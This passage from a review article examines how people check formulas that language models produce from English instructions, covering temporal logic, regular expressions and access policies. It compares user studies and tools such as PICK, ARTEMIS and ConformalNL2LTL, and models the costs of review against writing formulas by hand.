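Only the differences for "exactly one state" are statistically significant. They are also very large, since an odds ratio of 6.3 would raise a 20% success rate to about 61%. On the sentence about red and blue, the novices may even have done worse than the trained participants (p = 0.07 and 0.39).

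A likely explanation is that some requirements are hard to write but easy to recognise. A correct formula for "exactly one state" needs several nested operators, but the red states in a short trace are easy to count. By contrast, the formula for the sentence about red and blue, G(r → F b), follows a standard pattern, but judging a trace means checking that every red state has a blue one at the same time or later. One wrong candidate allows the trace "blue, red, then off forever". A participant who noticed only that both lights had been on would accept this trace and so vote against the correct formula.

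The researchers also tested whether the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than the trained groups. Across all three problems, the novices passed this test against both groups. On the red and blue sentence alone, the test was inconclusive against both. The pooled test treats the 150 answers as independent, although each person gave three, so its result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

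### Choosing a formula is easier than writing one

The trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK only had to choose one from a list that always included the correct formula. People with LTL training might have done much better with the same list. The comparison shows that novices using PICK can arrive at correct formulas about as often as trained people writing by hand. It doesn't show that judging traces works better than reading formulas, because no group in the study reviewed the LTL candidates or their back-translations directly. Researchers could test this by giving the same candidates to different groups as formulas, as English and as traces.

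The novices' results were still far better than chance, so most participants must have understood what they were judging. In these studies, a candidate needed four upvotes to win and was eliminated after two downvotes. If someone accepted or rejected every trace at random, the correct formula would have at most a 3/16 chance, or about 19%, of getting four upvotes before its second downvote.

Even so, 66 of the 150 outcomes were wrong, and quite a low error rate per trace could explain this. The correct formula allows exactly the traces that the user should accept, so every misjudged trace counts against it. PICK tolerates one such mistake. If someone judges 90% of traces correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of at most one error in 13 judgements is

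0.9¹³ + 13 × 0.1 × 0.9¹² ≈ 62%.

At 95% accuracy per trace, it would be about 86%. Real errors are less evenly spread, since a person who misunderstands the sentence will misjudge the same kind of trace every time. A higher threshold would do little to protect that person. Participants could change their earlier answers, but few did.

This may also explain why people who reached the correct formula for "on, then off for good" made a median of 16 judgements, compared with 10 for all participants. Participants who misjudged several traces would have eliminated all the candidates early and stopped.

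The study version of PICK also didn't yet lower its threshold for eliminating candidates that are hard to tell apart. To eliminate G(r → X G ¬r) for "exactly one state", participants would have had to reject two traces without red, which could differ only in the green and blue lights. So some people who judged every trace correctly may have had trouble reaching a result.

Participants also judged traces against a sentence that someone else had written, and were told to follow it rather than their own intuition about what it should mean. A real user knows what they want, which should make some traces easier to judge, but may have worded the sentence badly. Prasad and colleagues left out badly worded sentences because they couldn't say what a correct outcome would be.

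### Regular expressions and access control

The other two studies had control groups, so they come closer to showing whether examples help. For regular expressions, an example is a single string, such as a date. For access-control policies, which state who may do what, it is a request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade an assignment.

Each study had three groups of 50 people. People in the control group read four candidates and chose one, said none was correct, or said they were unsure. The other two groups judged examples in PICK, and only one of these groups could see the candidates. The table shows the share of correct outcomes.

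| Problem | Candidates only | Examples, candidates visible | Examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for financial and legal documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

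The first problem asked for words of at least two letters with a b in every even position. In the control group, 19 people chose an expression that matches only words of even length. It looks right but rejects "aba", which the description allows. People who only read the candidate expressions have to think of such a string themselves.

The groups that judged examples did better than the control group in all 14 comparisons, but only eight of the differences were significant at the usual 5% level. After a strict correction for making 14 comparisons, only the results for the a/b words and the dates remain significant. However, with only 50 people in each group and scores near 50%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 28 points, so the gains of 14 and 18 points on the server policy could well be real. The results suggest that examples help, but that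 how much they help varies a lot between problems.

Showing the candidates made no significant difference on any of the seven problems. The largest gap, on the 24-hour times, favoured the group that couldn't see them (84% against 66%, p = 0.06). In the regular expression study, 44 of the 50 people in each PICK group nevertheless said that seeing the list was or would be useful. The lack of a significant difference is encouraging for LTL, because a tool could hide formulas that most of its users can't read. But the comparison would have to be repeated with LTL, since everyone in the regular expression study had at least seen that notation before.

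The participants were crowdworkers, who had less at stake than a developer would, and some may have asked a language model for help. During a trial run of the access-control study, several people in the control condition finished suspiciously fast, so the researchers replaced the policy text with images. They also showed the LTL traces as images. The policies were textbook-sized, and real ones can be much longer. Prasad and colleagues argue that using short policies understates PICK's benefit, because nobody could carefully read several policies of hundreds of lines. That is plausible for policies but less certain for LTL, where the traces can also be large.

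### When people end up with no answer

In the dates problem, none of the model's candidates was correct. In the control group, 13 people recognised this, 32 chose a wrong expression and five were unsure. In the PICK groups, about two thirds correctly eliminated all four candidates. Experience didn't prevent mistakes in the control group, where none of the 13 participants who regularly used regular expressions got both this problem and the a/b words problem right.

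That figure probably overstates how well people detected the problem. Here, anyone who eliminated every candidate counted as correct, but careless answers also eliminate candidates, so some participants may have got the right result by misjudging dates.

In the access-control study, a correct policy was always on the list, yet people in each PICK group were two to four times as likely as those in the control group to eliminate every policy. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, judging examples changes the kind of mistake people make as well as the number. Control participants who made mistakes usually chose a policy that resembled the correct one but allowed slightly different requests, while PICK users who made mistakes more often ended with no policy.

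For a safety rule, an empty result is usually better than a slightly wrong rule, which can go into use without anyone noticing the error. But an empty result sometimes means the user has discarded a correct formula and has to start again. A user in a hurry may then accept the model's first suggestion without checking it.

Prasad and colleagues don't report how many of the 66 wrong outcomes in the LTL study were wrong formulas and how many were empty results, so the risk to a robot's owner is unclear. The tool would have wasted some people's time but let few bad formulas through if nearly all of the outcomes were empty. If most were wrong formulas, more than a third of all sessions could have ended with a faulty specification that the user believed they had checked.

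### Would multiple-choice questions cause fewer errors?

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) argues that people make too many mistakes when they label examples. Its tool, Socrates, asks multiple-choice questions about general behaviour instead. It works with programs that transform tables, nested data or images. When several candidate programs fit what the user has shown so far, Socrates looks for a kind of input on which they behave differently, groups the programs by what they do with it, and turns the groups into at most four answers. For example, it might ask whether a table with several rows for the same user should produce one row per user, one per user and date, or one for each original row.

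In a user study, 18 computer science students answered these questions and also labelled examples for earlier tools.

| Task | Multiple choice correct | Labels correct | Seconds per multiple-choice question | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
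| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy is highly significant, but labelling in this study was harder than accepting or rejecting a trace, because participants had to produce the correct output themselves by typing out a table or selecting every relevant object in a photo. One miscounted the messages sent to an address, and another overlooked a bicycle partly hidden in the background. Users of PICK don't have to produce anything, so the 64.1% is not an estimate of how well people judge traces. Guessing also helps more with multiple choice than with labelling, since a guess may be right one time in four.

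A mistake does more harm in Socrates than in PICK. Socrates removes every program that conflicts with an answer, so a single wrong choice eliminates the intended program. Sessions took 4.4 questions on average. If people answer 88.5% of the questions correctly and their errors are independent, they get through a session of that length without a mistake only about 58% of the time. Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks in another part of the evaluation, where a simulated user answered every question correctly. Requiring two conflicting answers before removing a program, as PICK does, would make Socrates safer but require more questions.

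Barnaby and colleagues didn't apply the method to temporal logic, but it would suit some of the faults described so far. Two questions would be enough for the three formulas in the running example:

- May the red light be on in more than one state if it stays off in the end?
- May the red light never be on at all?

Answering no to both questions leaves only the correct formula. Each question covers infinitely many traces if the states may contain other lights. Another possible question is whether p may become true arbitrarily late, which no finite set of traces can establish.

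The questions can be misworded or misread because they are in English. In Socrates, GPT-4o writes them from logical conditions, and nothing checks its wording. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the conditions are simple, but temporal conditions are easier to misread. If the first question said "on more than once", some people would think only of separate flashes. The trace "on, on, then off forever" avoids that problem. A tool could combine the two methods by showing a matching trace below each question.

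### Fewer judgements leave less room for mistakes

PICK chooses new traces in response to earlier answers, so the user has to be present throughout. Cunha and Macedo generate all the examples at once in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025), so an expert can label them later in one sitting. Their tool works with Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. It looks for a set of examples such that, for any two candidate specifications, at least one example satisfies one but not the other.

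Distinguishing N candidates that all differ in meaning requires at least log₂ N examples, because k yes/no labels can produce only 2ᵏ different patterns. It never requires more than N − 1, because each example can be chosen to split a remaining group of candidates in two. Nine candidates therefore require between four and eight examples. The PICK participants made a median of 13 judgements for nine formulas, partly because the winner needed four upvotes.

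Those extra judgements give some protection against errors, which the smallest possible set may not. In one of Cunha and Macedo's illustrations, a rule about access to a laboratory has four possible repairs, and two examples are enough to tell them apart. Each of the four ways to label those examples matches exactly one repair, so if the expert mislabels an example, the tool selects a wrong repair with no sign of the error. With more examples than the minimum, some combinations of labels match no repair, so at least some errors produce an empty result.

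Cunha and Macedo tested their algorithms on 28 requirements from Alloy exercises, using a correct specification and the most common wrong ones students had submitted. With 28 candidates, the faster algorithm produced a median of 14 examples. An algorithm that guarantees the smallest set needed roughly half as many when it finished, but it often ran out of time when there were many candidates. They believe labelling 14 examples is much easier than comparing 28 specifications, which seems likely, but they didn't test this with users. Someone who labels 95% of examples correctly would get all 14 right only about half the time, and the method doesn't allow for any mistakes.

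They plan to extend the method to temporal logic, where they expect users to find it even harder to compare candidates directly. The method could suit a robotics team whose domain expert knows how the robot should behave but has little time, if the tool added some redundant traces to catch labelling errors.

A language model can also write the examples. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 write test cases from English requirements, again for Alloy. The tests are written before any specification, so they can be used to check every candidate. But Cunha and Macedo point out in a later paper that such tests don't necessarily narrow the candidates down to one. A person still has to check whether the tests are right, since a model that writes both the tests and the formula may misread the requirement the same way in both. The GPT-5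 study covers only structural requirements, so it doesn't show how well a model would choose or label traces.

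## How much work does review take, and how much does it save?

A language model translates an instruction in seconds, so the main costs of using its formulas are human work and the harm from errors that nobody catches. It helps to keep four quantities apart: the time W to write a formula by hand, the time R to review a generated one, the time C to correct it, and the harm H from a wrong formula that passes, expressed in the same unit. Suppose reviewers send back a share s of the formulas, and a share e of all the instructions end with a wrong formula in use. The average cost per instruction is then

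R + s·C + e·H.

The total for writing by hand is W + h·H, where h is the share of handwritten formulas that are wrong. Even researchers who knew LTL got 28% of their translations wrong in the survey by Greenman and colleagues. Generating formulas can save hours of writing and still be worse overall if more errors get through and each one does a lot of damage.

### Why review a formula instead of a plan?

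The main argument for using a formula is that a person reviews it once and software then checks every plan against it, including the plans the robot makes after a road closes. A formula isn't strictly necessary, since a language model can turn an instruction directly into a plan and a person can look at the planned route on a map.

Reviewing a formula saves work only if the robot uses it often enough. If reviewing the formula takes two minutes and checking a route takes ten seconds, the review saves time after 12 routes. For a single trip, checking the route is quicker and shows what the robot is about to do. A mistake in the formula, such as a missing G in the parking lot rule, also affects every trip, while someone who checks the routes may notice the first one that crosses the lot.

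A formula also makes faults easier to trace, because users can tell whether the translation or the planning went wrong, as Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConformalNL2LTL*. If the planner is correct and finds a plan whenever one exists, the robot can fail only because of the formula. But adding a formula doesn't by itself make the robot right more often, so any advantage has to come from what people and software do with the formula afterwards. On 182 instructions, their method without any help translated 87.4% correctly, while a planner that skips the formula produced a correct plan for 88%.

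The main argument against human review, which Mendoza and colleagues made when they presented ARTEMIS, is that reading a formula can be as hard as writing one. They add that a generator can increase the work. An expert who writes a formula by hand considers only plausible readings of the sentence, whereas a model also produces readings that no expert would accept. If there are three plausible candidates and 30 erroneous ones, someone who reviews them one at a time may have to go through all 33.

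### Has anyone timed it?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how long some people take to review temporal logic formulas with how long others take to review plans or code for the same tasks. In Hurley and colleagues' STL experiment, people who only had to answer took about two minutes per specification, but no group reviewed plans or wrote specifications for comparison.

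Measurements from neighbouring fields help only a little in estimating the work of review. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students added missing specifications to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. With an AI tool, they succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks and took 6.2 minutes on average. Each task came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, so the students could tell when they had finished, but a person reviewing a temporal logic formula rarely has such tests.

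Other evidence is opinion. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI shifts human effort from writing specifications to checking them. It cites an experiment on generated scenarios in Gherkin, a structured English format for software tests, in which 91.7% of the ratings for time savings were in the top two categories. People who feel that a tool saves time may be right, but they may also be checking its output less carefully than their own work. The same paper cites a review of 74 studies on language models and requirements. Most of the studies measured output quality in controlled settings, and few involved use in industry.

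*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on code. It describes a system that translates generated Python into unambiguous English, mostly by fixed rules, and highlights the lines most likely to differ from what the user asked for. The user confirms or corrects those lines, and software checks the remaining technical details. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 28.7% to 73.2% of programs passed their tests before this process, and 65.4% to 93.5% passed after it. In a user study, the system also gave a better trade-off between validation time and correctness than the other methods tested.

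The researchers had first examined about 400 bugs in programs written by two models. The English description showed the incorrect behaviour for 82% of one model's bugs and 83% of the other's. In most of those cases, a reader needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it. This supports reviewing a readable intermediate text in small pieces. However, the two experienced programmers who decided which bugs were visible had the error messages, while an ordinary user doesn't know there is a bug to find.

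### ARTEMIS: smaller questions

Mendoza and colleagues designed ARTEMIS so that users judge small traces and need to judge fewer of them. For the autopilot requirement that they also use to explain NASA's structured English, it works like this:

1. A language model splits the requirement into phrases and writes several structured-English versions of each. "Exceeding sensor limits" becomes "upon limit" or "whenever limit". "Shall latch an autopilot pullup" has nine versions, including "immediately pullup" and "at next point pullup".
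2. The user checks that the phrases together cover the whole requirement and that each could fit one of the fields of the structured English.
3. For each phrase, software generates traces on which its versions differ, and the user accepts or rejects them.
4. A fixed algorithm joins the remaining versions into one sentence and translates it into a formula.

The whole requirement has five propositions, but traces for the pull-up phrase show only one. The user might see a trace in which the pull-up command is off at first and on in the next state, and then decide whether this counts as latching a pull-up. The user never has to compare the 18 full requirements that can result from combining two versions of one phrase with nine of another.

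A phrase's meaning usually depends on the rest of the sentence, so showing it alone needs some justification. ARTEMIS gives each version of the phrase a stand-in formula and checks that the full formula can reduce to it. For example, the full formula G((¬fail ∧ limit) → X pullup) requires exactly X pullup on a trace where the autopilot never fails and the sensor exceeds its limit only in the first state. If the user rejects a short trace that satisfies X pullup, there is a full trace they would reject for the same reason, so ARTEMIS can drop every full formula containing that version.

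Step 2 is simple but important. One faulty split omitted the condition that the pilot is not in control. None of the later traces would then have included the pilot, so the user could have judged them all correctly and still approved the wrong requirement.

### Halving the candidates

LTLTalk compares two candidates at a time. Each answer is guaranteed to remove only one of them, so n candidates may take n − 1 traces. ARTEMIS considers all the candidates for a phrase together. It looks for the trace t that maximises

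min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t).

If half the candidates allow the trace and half forbid it, either answer removes half.

Suppose there are 16 candidates of the form "p within N steps", with N from 1 to 16, and the user wants p within one step. A pairwise method might first compare the deadlines of 15 and 16 steps by showing a trace in which p first becomes true after 16 steps. The user rejects it, which removes only the 16-step deadline. If the method continues in this order, it needs 15 traces. A method that halves the candidates first shows a trace in which p becomes true after nine steps, and the rejection removes eight deadlines. Traces with delays of five, three and two steps then leave only the one-step deadline, so this method needs four traces.

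A trace can't always split the candidates in half. If the 16 candidates were all of the form "p first becomes true after *exactly* N steps", each with a different N, no trace could satisfy two of them, and rejecting a trace would remove only one candidate. Mendoza and colleagues prove that the number of traces grows with the logarithm of n for nearly all sets of candidates. Their proof gives every logically possible set equal weight, but the candidates a model writes for one sentence are not a random set. The trace counts in their tests are better evidence, and they did follow log₂ n.

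The method helps most when the candidate list is long. One thousand candidates could require 999 traces under pairwise elimination, but only ten if every trace splits the remaining candidates evenly. A tool can then generate many more candidates without adding much review work, which makes it more likely that a correct one is among them.

### What the ARTEMIS evaluation measured

The evaluation used 218 real requirements from five datasets. For three of them, experts had listed every reading they considered reasonable, up to 64 per requirement. The last two columns show how many times more often ARTEMIS succeeded than the best competing method, with each of two language models.

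| Dataset | Requirements | Plausible formulas for each | Gain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gain, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical ventilator | 121 | 1–64 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Robots working with people in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1–10 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Lockheed Martin aviation (LMCPS) | 15 | 1–20 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Driving, robotics and electronics (DeepSTL) | 14 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Thales indoor positioning | 22 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
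| All | 218 | | 1.57 | 1.43 |

"Succeeded" here means that at least one of ten candidates matched a plausible formula, so the 1.57-fold gain isn't a gain in the accuracy of a single translation. On 101 requirements that the older tool SynthTL couldn't split up, ARTEMIS succeeded on only 61% with Gemini and 27% with GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and a stronger one might benefit less from structured English. The test also favours ARTEMIS, because every requirement had a plausible formula that the structured English could express.

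To compare effort, Mendoza and colleagues used a program in place of a human user. The program accepted or rejected each trace according to a formula that an expert had approved. The researchers counted how many traces it took until one formula remained and how many variables each trace contained.

| | LTLTalk | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces for one requirement | 93 | 11 |
| Average number of states in a trace | 2.6 | 3.1 |
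| Average time to generate traces | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest time to generate traces | 273 seconds | 2,437 seconds |

Across all the requirements, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces on average, and its traces had 1.4 times fewer variables. The headline figure of 2.52 applies to requirements with more than ten candidates, and the largest reduction was 10.83-fold. These figures show that reviewers answer fewer and smaller questions, but they don't measure how much time reviewers save. A trace about one phrase may be quicker to judge than one about the whole requirement, or the missing context may make people hesitate. The counts also leave out the check in step 2, which Mendoza and colleagues consider negligible, and the waiting time, which reached about 40 minutes in the worst case.

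The simulation was also easier than real use. For 31 of the requirements (14%), the model hadn't produced a plausible formula after 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates. A real user would have answered all the questions for those requirements with no chance of a correct result. Generation also stopped as soon as a plausible candidate appeared, which a real tool can't detect.

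The simulated user never made a mistake. In both LTLTalk and ARTEMIS, one wrong answer removes the correct candidate. ARTEMIS has no equivalent of the second downvote that PICK requires before removing a candidate. If a user judges each trace with 95% accuracy and errors are independent, the chance of making no mistake is about 57% for 11 traces and under 1% for 93.

Mendoza and colleagues conclude that generating and validating candidates now takes less manual effort than translating by hand. Their argument compares growth rates and holds only if erroneous candidates don't vastly outnumber plausible ones. In the Thales and DeepSTL datasets, each requirement has a single plausible formula. An expert would have to write down one reading and a user with 100 candidates would have to judge about seven traces, but nobody has timed which is faster.

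### Asking only when the models are unsure

ARTEMIS involves a person in every requirement. Under selective review, the system asks for help only when it is unsure and otherwise uses the formula without anyone looking at it. ConformalNL2LTL does this while it builds the formula, one symbol at a time:

1. The system asks GPT-4o ten times for the next operator or proposition, given the instruction and the formula so far.
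2. It discards invalid answers, merges synonyms and calculates how often each remaining answer occurred.
3. It keeps the answers whose share reaches a threshold. If only one is left, it adds that symbol to the formula.
4. If several are left, it puts the same question to DeepSeek V3 and keeps only the answers that pass the threshold for both models.
5. If there is still more than one, a person chooses. If none is correct, the person stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

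For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the valid answers at one step might be "red box" twice, "red package" once and "green bottle" once. After the system merges "red box" and "red package", "red box" has 75% of the answers and "green bottle" has 25%. With a threshold of 30%, only "red box" remains and nobody has to answer a question. With a threshold of 20%, both answers remain, so the system consults DeepSeek.

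The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a close relative of conformal risk control. For each of 200 instructions with correct formulas, the researchers recorded the lowest share that either model gave a correct symbol at any step. For a target of 95% correct translations, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these 200 values. Raising the target to 99% lowers the threshold to the second-lowest value, so more answers pass and the system asks more questions.

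Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that, on average, the share of correct formulas will be at least the target. Like Wang and colleagues, they assume that new instructions come from the same source as the examples. They also assume that the person chooses the correct option whenever it is on the list.

What counts as correct also depends on who wrote the example formulas. One instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass. It is unclear whether the delivery should start only after street 4. The researchers chose one reading and counted the other as an error. A user who meant the other could get the wrong formula without being asked which they meant.

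| Target | Correct, two models | Formulas with a question, two models | Correct, GPT-4o only | Formulas with a question, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The results come from ten runs with about 20 test instructions each, so one percentage point is about two instructions. The effect of the added model is still far too large to be chance, and the extra computing replaced most of the human work. Asking GPT-4o more often also helps. With a target of 95% and no second model, raising the number of answers per step from five to ten cut the share of formulas with a question from 58% to 30%.

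At the 95% target with both models, the system sent no questions to a human, so a team that chooses this setting in effect gives up human review. About one translation in 18 still failed. Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the first state. The correct formula is F(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3). If both models give the wrong bracket high confidence, the system does not send the translation to a human.

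Answering the system's questions takes some knowledge of LTL, because the person has to choose the next symbol of an unfinished formula, which may mean deciding whether to close a bracket. The experiments included no test users, so we have to assume how often people choose correctly. If we assume they do so 90% of the time and each affected formula involves one question, wrong choices would spoil about 0.4% of all formulas with two models and a 99% target. With GPT-4o alone, they would spoil about 3.7%, which would put the 99% target out of reach.

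The other assumption failed more visibly. Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the thresholds from delivery tasks and tested them on new kinds of instructions, which involved communication, conversation with people and exploring unknown areas. With a target of 99%, only 84.5% of the translations were correct. The failure rate rose from under 1% to 15.5%, but the share of formulas that led to a question rose only from 4% to 6%. Some of these failures were probably translations that stopped without producing a formula, which is harmless, but the results don't list them separately.

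Selective review also requires an expert to provide the 200 correct formulas at the start, which takes 1,000 minutes if each formula takes five. If reviewing a formula takes two minutes and the system makes 96% of reviews unnecessary, it saves an average of 1.92 minutes per instruction and makes up for the initial work after about 520 instructions. A robot that receives new instructions all day would reach that number quickly, but a team with 50 safety requirements would spend more time than it saved.

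The saving depends just as much on how well the doubt scores separate correct formulas from incorrect ones. At a 10% risk budget, the STL system by Wang and colleagues left about 65% of the formulas for human review, whereas a perfect score would have left 38%.

### How many errors does an imperfect reviewer let through?

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000 formulas, of which 20% are wrong. A reviewer accepts 80% of the correct formulas and 40% of the wrong ones.

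| | Accepted | Sent back |
|---|---|---|
| 800 right formulas | 640 | 160 |
| 200 wrong formulas | 80 | 120 |

The reviewer catches more than half of the errors, yet 80 of the 720 accepted formulas, or 11%, are still wrong. Of the 280 formulas sent back, 160 were right, which is 57%. More generally, if p is the share of wrong formulas, m the share of those that the reviewer accepts and a the share of right formulas that the reviewer accepts, the error rate after review is

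p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·a).

Each row of the next table changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Wrong formulas accepted | Share of accepted formulas that are wrong | Share of returned formulas that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 11.1% | 57% |
| The model gets 10% wrong instead of 20% | 40 | 5.3% | 75% |
| The reviewer accepts 20% of wrong formulas instead of 40% | 40 | 5.9% | 50% |
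| The reviewer accepts 90% of right formulas instead of 80% | 80 | 10.0% | 40% |

A better model and a more alert reviewer reduce the remaining errors by about the same amount. Reducing false alarms saves correction work, but the same 80 wrong formulas stay in use.

With a very good model, false alarms become as much of a problem for a human reviewer as for a machine judge. If only 3% of the 1,000 formulas are wrong, the same reviewer catches 18 errors, misses 12 and sends back 194 correct formulas. The reviewer might also catch a smaller share of the errors, because those a good model still makes may be harder to see.

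### When is reviewing cheaper than writing?

Adding times to the same illustration shows which improvements are worth paying for. Assume that writing a formula takes 15 minutes, reviewing one takes two, and dealing with a returned formula takes ten and always ends with a correct one. Assume also that 5% of handwritten formulas are wrong. With the original 20% error rate, the average cost per instruction in minutes is:

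- by hand: 15 + 0.05H
- generated and reviewed: 2 + 0.28 × 10 + 0.08H = 4.8 + 0.08H

Generating and reviewing a formula takes as much time overall as writing it by hand when H, the time lost to an undetected error, is 340 minutes. If an undetected error takes an hour to debug, generating and reviewing takes much less time overall. If it takes more than about six hours, writing by hand takes less time overall, even though it is three times as much work at the start. An error that makes a robot damage equipment or injure someone is far worse than six hours of lost work.

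Cutting each review from two minutes to one would only move the break-even point from 340 minutes to about 373. But if the reviewer accepted 20% of the wrong formulas instead of 40%, using generated formulas would take 5.2 + 0.04H minutes, which is less than writing by hand however harmful an error is. That would remain true even if each review took six minutes.
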